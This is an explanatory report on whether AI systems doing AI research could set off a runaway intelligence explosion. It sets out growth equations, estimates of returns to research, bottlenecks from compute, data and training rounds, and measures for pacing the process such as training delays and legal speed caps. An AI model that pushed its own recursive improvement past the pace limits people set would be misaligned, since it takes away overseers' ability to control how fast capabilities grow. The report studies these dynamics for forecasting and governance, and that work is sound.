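On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been unproven since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November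 2026) used separate computer checks to confirm the proof, a broader result and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

Alpöge played an important part in the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes the mathematician's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows that a mathematician with an AI can do what no mathematician had managed without one, but not whether Claude would have found the right approach by itself.

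The proof is also evidence that AI's advantage goes beyond speed and number. A person writing 100 lines of Lean a day could type out the 76,000-line version in 760 days, a short time compared with the careers that mathematicians have spent on the problem. They had probably lacked the ideas. Speed may still have helped Claude and Alpöge find those ideas, by letting them try and discard many more approaches than a person could.

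In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. The model appears to be at least as reliable on such problems as the experts who set them, and it is far cheaper to use.

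But someone had already chosen those problems and defined them precisely. The same model failed most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, and no model in Epoch AI's November tests met the standard for an employee. Models' performance in AI research is similarly uneven. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

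These results rule out one possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion, that human ability might be close to the highest level any mind can reach. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, GPT-6 Astra and Claude are general models that also write code, memos and spreadsheets, so getting better at one kind of work may help them with others. The gap between their performance in physics and on spreadsheets shows that this connection is still weak, since an AI can surpass the best people in one field while failing at work that thousands of ordinary professionals do every day.

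Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to be superhuman in general at the start. An AI that was excellent at AI research but bad at bookkeeping could still design a successor that was good at both. AI research resembles the work AI already excels at, because a program can often score the result. It also resembles freelance work, because someone has to decide what is worth making and notice when a bad product gets a good score.

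## When AI research done by AI speeds itself up

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research raises a whole economy's productivity. In it, a growing research workforce speeds up progress, but new ideas also get harder to find. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion apply this equation to AI.

### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed of progress, d*A*/d*t*:

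d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β).

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much compute to reach the same level of ability. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant that sets the units. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to work with:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* · *L*^λ / *A*^β.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results, λ is below 1. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

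The exponent β (unrelated to the β in METR's curve) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the rate at which the same researchers can grow *A* falls by a factor of 2^β. At β = 1, a team that took one year to double *A* needs two years for the next doubling and four for the one after.

Progress stays steady if the workforce grows just fast enough to make up for the problems getting harder. The growth rate this takes depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If *r* is ½, the workforce has to grow 10% a year for *A* to grow 5% a year.

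The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists. From 1948 to 2014, research effort in the United States grew 5.15% a year, almost thirtyfold in total, while total factor productivity rose 1.41% a year, to about two and a half times its starting level. Assuming that λ is 1, the economists estimate β at about 3.1, which makes *r* about 0.32. With that β, each doubling of productivity would take a workforce of constant size more than eight times as long as the one before.

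*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refitted the equation to the same figures and got an *r* of 0.25. It also found that the data provide very little information about λ and β separately. Research effort and productivity rose so steadily together that 66 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating them separately. The data can't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. So the US figures show that ideas get harder to find only if we already believe that more research produces more progress, a reasonable belief that these data don't establish.

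### Letting AI do the research

In Jones's equation, the number of researchers comes from outside, and better technology doesn't change it. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If models become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(λ − β),

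where *c* = *δk*^λ. Each doubling of *A* now has two opposite effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time, and if β is larger, progress slows down. Since *r* is λ/β, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

In the simple examples from earlier sections, with λ equal to 1, *r* is 0.63 if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, and 1.71 if each takes 50% more.

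In Cunningham and colleagues' more general version of the condition, a 1% rise in *A* must increase d*A*/d*t* by more than 1%. They point out that the size of this increase can change as *A* grows, so progress might accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

The assumption that *L* grows in proportion to *A* is less secure if *A* measures how efficiently developers train models, because better training produces a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to *A*, but say this is questionable. It may underestimate the effect of better models, since no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. It could also overestimate the effect if a more capable model is only slightly better at research.

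### Estimates of *r*

If *A* and *L* have both grown steadily for a long time, *r* is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *L*. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months. Erdil and colleagues measured labour by the number of people publishing papers on the subject, and divided the two growth rates to get an *r* of 1.45.

This shortcut can be badly wrong. Stockfish, a free chess program, has detailed records of its improvement and the testing behind it. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so the shortcut gives an *r* of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements, they got 0.83, which is below the threshold. The shortcut is unreliable when λ is small, and they estimated λ at 0.39 for Stockfish.

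Their estimates for software are:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the cheapest plan, for example) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The interval for chess comes from its standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises this research, gives the chess result the most weight because it has the best data, and on that basis finds weak evidence against a runaway acceleration. However, the input for chess is the number of tests run on proposed changes to the program, which measures experiments rather than researchers. The chess result is therefore an odd guide to what would happen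 if a company had far more AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached higher figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which equals λ/β when effort grows steadily. They started with Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. This estimate leaves out improvements made after pre-training, which they thought might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, since the efficiency data leave out most of their value. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, while AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not.

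Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three subfields of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rougher estimate in September 2026 that counts computing as well as labour as research input. They took both algorithmic efficiency and total research input to be tripling each year, which puts the returns at about 1. They also list an estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year when improvements made after pre-training are included, which would put the returns at about 2.1. In both cases, the returns to labour alone would be lower, because part of the progress comes from extra computing.

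### Why the data are weak

These estimates share much of the same data and methods, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be. Ho worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, and Eth and Davidson started from the 2024 ones. Except for chess, Erdil and colleagues based each software estimate on a single average rate of improvement over several years. They combined that rate with a very loose starting assumption, that *r* was probably between 0.03 and 37. One average rate can narrow that range a great deal, but it can't show whether Jones's equation describes the field at all.

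Counting authors is a crude way to measure labour. A student with one paper counts as much as someone who works on the problem full time, and engineers at companies that don't publish aren't counted. The estimate of *r* also depends on how the field is defined. The estimate for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew about 90% a year, which is possible because deep learning for vision was tiny in 2012. If much of the progress came from a wider group of researchers that grew 50% a year, *r* would be about 2.3, and if the true research effort grew 150% a year, it would be about 1.

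Another problem is that growing compute probably makes *r* look too high. Computing power and software improved together throughout the period, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments and training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a great deal of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would miss some gains of this kind.

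The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. Converting *A* into a number of AI workers depends on how much compute it takes to run a model. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs to learn a task. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for all three. Epoch AI therefore warns that an *r* of 1 doesn't always separate fading from accelerating progress in these fields.

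An *r* above 1 seems somewhat more likely than not for AI research as companies have done it so far, with a growing stock of chips. A software-driven explosion depends on *r* when the stock of chips is fixed, and for that case the evidence doesn't clearly favour a value above or below 1. Better estimates would have to come from AI companies, or from experiments that give research teams different amounts of labour and compute.

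### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out what would happen if the central estimates were right. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Since λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. For progress to become ten times as fast, *A* has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine, and add up the lengths of the doublings:

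4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, AI research would be moving about ten times as fast as today, making what is now a year's worth of progress in about five weeks. Over the whole 17 months, the average would be about 2.4 times today's pace, since nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace. The average is lower than the final pace because most of the acceleration comes near the end.

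The same sum also shows where the model breaks down. As the number of doublings increases, 0.76ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 4.5/0.24, or about 19 months. The model therefore has infinitely many doublings finished by month 19. Solving the equation exactly gives the growth rate after *t* months:

growth rate = starting rate / (1 − *t*/*T*),

where *T* is 19 months. Progress is ten times as fast when *t*/*T* is 0.9. So whatever the values of λ and β, this model reaches tenfold speed nine tenths of the way to infinity.

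The model has to fail before then, because its thirtieth doubling would take little more than an hour and would leave AI a billion times as efficient as at the start, on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware can only run so fast, and that economists have tested the equation only on growth of a few per cent a year. The model's results for earlier dates are easier to believe. After 12 months, for example, research in the model runs 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

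The 17 months depend on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio, *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If they duplicated one another's work, we would expect progress to be less than twice as fast. Both exponents are also very uncertain. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.43, *r* would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and progress would become ten times as fast after about 37 months instead of 17.

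On the other hand, Chan and colleagues assume that fully automated research starts at today's pace. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would presumably speed it up immediately. Eth and Davidson guess that software would then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the whole schedule would shrink in proportion, and tenfold speed would come less than four months after full automation.

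### If returns are below 1

An *r* of 0.7 lies within one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals and just below another. The table repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation with λ still at 1.40 but with larger values of β:

| | *r* = 1.39 (β = 1.01) | *r* = 1 (β = 1.40) | *r* = 0.7 (β = 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
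| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 10 years |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 30 years |

The three cases look much alike for the first few months, so an observer might not be able to tell during that time whether an acceleration had begun. Nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take either 17 months or three decades, depending on the case. The current evidence on *r* is too weak to rule out either.

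A company that had just automated its research could make very fast progress for about a year, even if the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. Eth and Davidson also work through an *r* of 0.7, but with a λ of 1 and a first doubling that takes only a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, compared with about six times at a steady 4.5 months per doubling.

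### How large the acceleration could be

Since no real process reaches infinity, a forecast needs a starting speed for research and a point where progress would end. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds both to the model. It starts with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The number of chips stays fixed, which limits the number of experiments. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range.

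They put the first of these numbers, the immediate speed-up in software progress, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. In a survey they used, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress as a whole 2 to 20 times as fast. The simulation's own formula gives 15 times for software. In all these estimates, speed rises far less than the 900-fold increase in labour, because researchers hinder one another and have to share the chips. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 would imply a speed-up of almost 14,000 times, another sign that this value can't hold for very large workforces.

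The second number is the returns to AI labour when chips are fixed. This is *r* multiplied by the share of progress that comes from labour rather than from computing for experiments, and progress again accelerates if it is above 1. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached the median in these steps:

| Step | Estimate after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with the figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
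| Double it, because better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Allow for experiments no longer getting more compute each year | 3 |
| Allow for researchers no longer having larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure comes directly from data on research effort and progress, and the rest depend heavily on judgement. Without the doubling for capability, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would fade. The median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that progress would accelerate at all.

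The third number is how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, where it can't make any better use of the chips. Davidson and Houlden put this between 6 and 16 factors of ten. In their model, the returns to labour fall steadily towards zero as software approaches the ceiling. In the median case, the ceiling is eleven factors of ten away, but the returns fall below 1 after less than two, and progress slows down from then on.

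They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A "year of progress" means the amount AI has recently improved each year from software and hardware together. They assume that half of this comes from software, so three years of progress would take six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a completely new way of building AI.

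Most of this forecast doesn't depend on the feedback loop. Suppose that research got its immediate speed-up and then simply stayed at that pace. The assumed range of speed-ups would by itself give these chances:

| Progress | Full simulation | Pace stays at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 21% |
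| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it fades roughly cancel out. The one-year forecast therefore depends mainly on how much faster research would become as soon as AI took it over, and much less on whether returns are above or below 1. The feedback greatly affects the chance of a short, extreme burst, but it is weak in the median case, since each doubling of software at first raises the pace by only about 3.5%, compared with 31% in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

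The simulation may overstate the burst because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but that version also starts with higher returns and a more distant ceiling, which probably explains the increase.

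The ceiling is the number they are least sure of. To estimate it, they assume that training such an AI takes about 10²⁸ operations and compare that with the roughly 10²⁴ a human brain performs while growing up and learning. Allowing for error, they estimate that AI could improve by two to six factors of ten before it learns as efficiently as people do. They then add another four to ten, because people learn from a limited amount of often poor material and because evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The largest gain they cite from past AI research is much smaller, about two factors of ten in three years for models at the level of GPT-2. If the ceiling were only three factors of ten away, better software could supply at most about three years of progress at the recent pace, however fast the AI researchers worked.

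## What could slow or stop the feedback

A company with 20 million AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on the chips it owns, find data to train on, and wait for training runs to finish. Any of these could hold progress back even if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. A research step that AI can't do, a physical limit, or a decision to slow down could also hold it back.

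### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually test an idea in AI by training a model with it, which takes chips. More or better researchers might get by with less compute, by choosing experiments carefully or running them at a smaller scale. If they can't, millions of AI agents doing research would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can stand in for compute. They added compute to Jones's equation and used σ, the elasticity of substitution from the economic models, to describe how easily labour replaces it. What it takes for progress to run away on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ:

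- If σ is above 1, *r* only has to be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to be above 1. With an *r* of 1.39, labour would have to make up at least 72% of spending.
- If σ is below 1, the chips cap how much research gets done. Progress runs away only if ideas get easier to find over time, and in that case a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without any AI.

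The cap can be as low as it was for remote work in the economic models. If labour starts with a third of research spending and σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort only 1.5-fold.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies buy. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money should use about σ% more compute per employee. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily substitute for compute.

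The conclusion reverses if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose an experiment is informative about the next big model only if it is at least a thousandth of that model's size. The number of such experiments a company can afford then depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but training runs grew even faster. If the price of compute halves while training runs grow tenfold, each experiment costs five times as much. On the first view, companies bought far more compute as it became cheap, as they would if it could replace people, whereas on this view they spent a growing share of their money on experiments that were becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ on this second view is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the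 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

| Data or method | σ for compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

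Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which undermines the optimistic estimate. They also point out that allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the amount of compute were all that mattered.

The pessimistic estimate uses worse data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

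More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments might remove it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and that AI researchers could improve the methods. But the methods would have to keep improving. A company that learned to extrapolate from experiments a tenth of the size could run ten times as many, but the number would then be capped at that higher level.

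### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the progress that people credit to better software may come from larger training runs. By one earlier estimate, training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a design that the transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76 times.

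Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. When the researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extrapolate an advantage of roughly 77-fold for 2017 training runs and 352-fold for 2023 ones. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at the 2023 scale, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, and more than ten of those come from the two changes that depend on scale.

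If training runs had stopped growing in 2017, the switch to the transformer would have helped much less. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might also overlook the next such invention, because an idea that saves a lot of compute in a full training run can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. This lends some support to the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

But a leading company's fixed stock of chips would still be enormous. The company could immediately use any invention that works at today's scale, and would lose only the additional gains from growing further. The extrapolation is also long, because the largest model in the experiments had just 29 million parameters (adjustable weights). And the study ends in 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

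### Data

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress past 2028. Hiring experts to write more examples may help only for a while, because people may have little to teach an AI that is better than they are.

Models can make their own training data where they can check their own answers. A model might attempt the same programming problem a thousand times and learn from the attempts that pass the tests. AI research also offers many quick checks. But in biology, an experiment may take months, and a model can't get the result sooner by thinking harder. Ord suggests that even unlimited compute might not make today's kinds of AI good at work whose results can't be scored reliably.

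A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. The shortage could still slow AI research, because there is also no quick way to test whether a problem is worth working on.

AI researchers could also find ways to learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most past improvements in algorithms did this, which would make a data shortage less likely. Choosing better data also helps, though perhaps not by much. Gundlach and colleagues describe a comparison in which how efficiently models learned differed by no more than a factor of three across most older collections of web text, although the creators of a newer collection report a tenfold gain.

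### Steps that AI cannot do

The weak-link argument about the economy also applies to a single company. Suppose AI can speed up nine tenths of a research project, but the last tenth, such as choosing what to work on, stays at human speed. If the project used to take 100 days, the human part still takes ten. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speed-up. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, a 9.2-fold speed-up. However fast AI gets, the project can't take less than ten days, so it speeds up at most tenfold.

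If a tenth of the work still needs people, research can speed up at most tenfold, which would still fit ten years of research into one. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if only 1% of the work still needs people, it rises to a hundredfold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which each 1% improvement in AI shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by *μ*%. Suppose that AI labour is plentiful, the number of human researchers is fixed, and research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. The speed of research then depends on how fast the human share shrinks, and under Jones's equation progress accelerates if *μ* × *r* is above 1. With an *r* of 1.39, each doubling of AI's efficiency would have to eliminate about two fifths of the remaining human work. That is a demanding rate,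 though it could be lower if some tasks can partly make up for others. The paper leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could be a bottleneck even if AI did every task.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback across the economy as well as within software. In its model, research in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Steps that AI can't do don't change the outcome,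 as long as automation spreads quickly enough.

This shows only that an explosion could happen despite such steps. The speed of automation is an assumption of the model, and Chan and colleagues point out that there is no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. The result also relies on better hardware and more investment, so it is weaker evidence on whether software alone could cause an explosion within months on a company's existing chips.

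### Why the length of a round matters

AI progress comes in rounds, because a company has to design and train a model before that model can help with the next one. The usual equations treat this progress as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and argues that it matters more than most models of AI progress allow.

The standard continuous equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^p.

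In Jones's notation, the exponent *p* is 1 + λ − β, so *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, both happen to be about 1.39. *A* grows exponentially when *p* is 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when *p* is above 1.

If *A* grows in rounds instead of continuously, it never becomes infinite, because only so many rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that *A* starts at 2 and gains *A*² in every round. It goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fourth round, which is faster than any exponential growth. In the continuous equation with the same rule, where *p* is 2, *A* reaches infinity halfway through the first round.

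Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. In Solomonoff's example, computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, growth reaches infinity even if each one adds only the same small amount.

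Real rounds almost certainly have a minimum length. If Solomonoff's rounds could never be shorter than three months, the first four doublings would take three years and nine months, and after that speed would grow 16-fold every year. That would be very fast, but the growth would be steady and speed would never become infinite. Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, and that this is the usual result when a model includes rounds. For example, if some measure of AI grew 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year without ever becoming infinite.

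If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, that could also limit the pace of progress long before it became infinite. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, whereas in their calculation each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, progress would never exceed 1.5 times today's pace. If each run brought an eightfold gain, progress could reach 4.5 times today's pace.

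Companies can partly get around this. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Ord observes that the loops take anywhere from seconds, for an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, to decades, for replacing the machines that print today's chips. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI capable, and would probably run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines took over from people, settle at a much faster steady rate, and eventually level off.

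Adding AI researchers may not shorten a round much. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, because some computations have to wait for earlier ones and researchers have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results. Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard models still hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it rises too slowly, automating research speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

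AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes, but they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion of technology, but says that forecasts of its timing leave out a number that researchers have barely studied. Researchers could measure it by giving increasingly large teams of agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

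### Physical ceilings

Progress on a fixed stock of chips must eventually stop, because each chip can do only so much useful work. Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, estimate this limit, but their range is too wide to show whether an explosion would be brief or enormous. New chips would raise the limit, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the supply.

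An intelligence explosion could also stop well short of what physics allows. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible AI on the same chips, and that the best silicon chip may be far worse than what other materials could achieve. Moving to a new kind of AI or chip could restart progress, but might take a long time. Even a perfect reasoner would have limits, because it would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead.

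### Deliberate limits

People could also choose to slow the process down, which Chalmers thought was the most likely obstacle. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, according to the explanation quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The essay was a sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown in AI development, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

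Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay hurts Anthropic, but it probably does little to slow AI progress as a whole while rivals keep training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes another measure, which acts more directly on the feedback. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum length for a round. The wait adds only about 15% to a three-month round but would double a two-week round, so it would slow progress most if an explosion were under way.

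According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the essay's proposals include a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a similar cap on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. An advantage of such limits is that regulators wouldn't need to know whether *r* is above 1. Ord's analysis implies that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will run away, but regulators could enforce a cap by measuring how fast AI is improving now. They would need access to the companies' internal models and data, and an agreed measure of capability.

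A cap would also have to apply to everyone. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse a badly designed rule to slow every company except its favourite. Competition between countries is harder to control. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit only in the United States might slow the most advanced AI for about that long before Chinese developers caught up.

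## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies already use AI to build their next models, so the feedback has begun in at least a weak form. Its strength depends partly on uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In the best-known experiment on uplift, people using AI couldn't tell whether it was speeding them up or slowing them down, so self-reports may not be a reliable way to measure it.

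### Why self-reports mislead

In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks from open-source projects they regularly worked on. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In February, METR (2026) published raw results from a follow-up study. They showed some evidence of a speed-up, but METR called them very weak evidence of its size. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. The measured speed-up would be too small if the programmers who gain most from AI stayed away or held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Some programmers also ran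 several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably helping them more than it had a year earlier.

Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the benefit. Suppose the furniture maker's accountant uses AI to make ten charts in one hour, when making them by hand would have taken ten. She has worked ten times as fast, but the firm has gained much less than that if she would have made only one of the charts without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of technical workers published in May. Cunningham and colleagues put the survey's self-reported productivity gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

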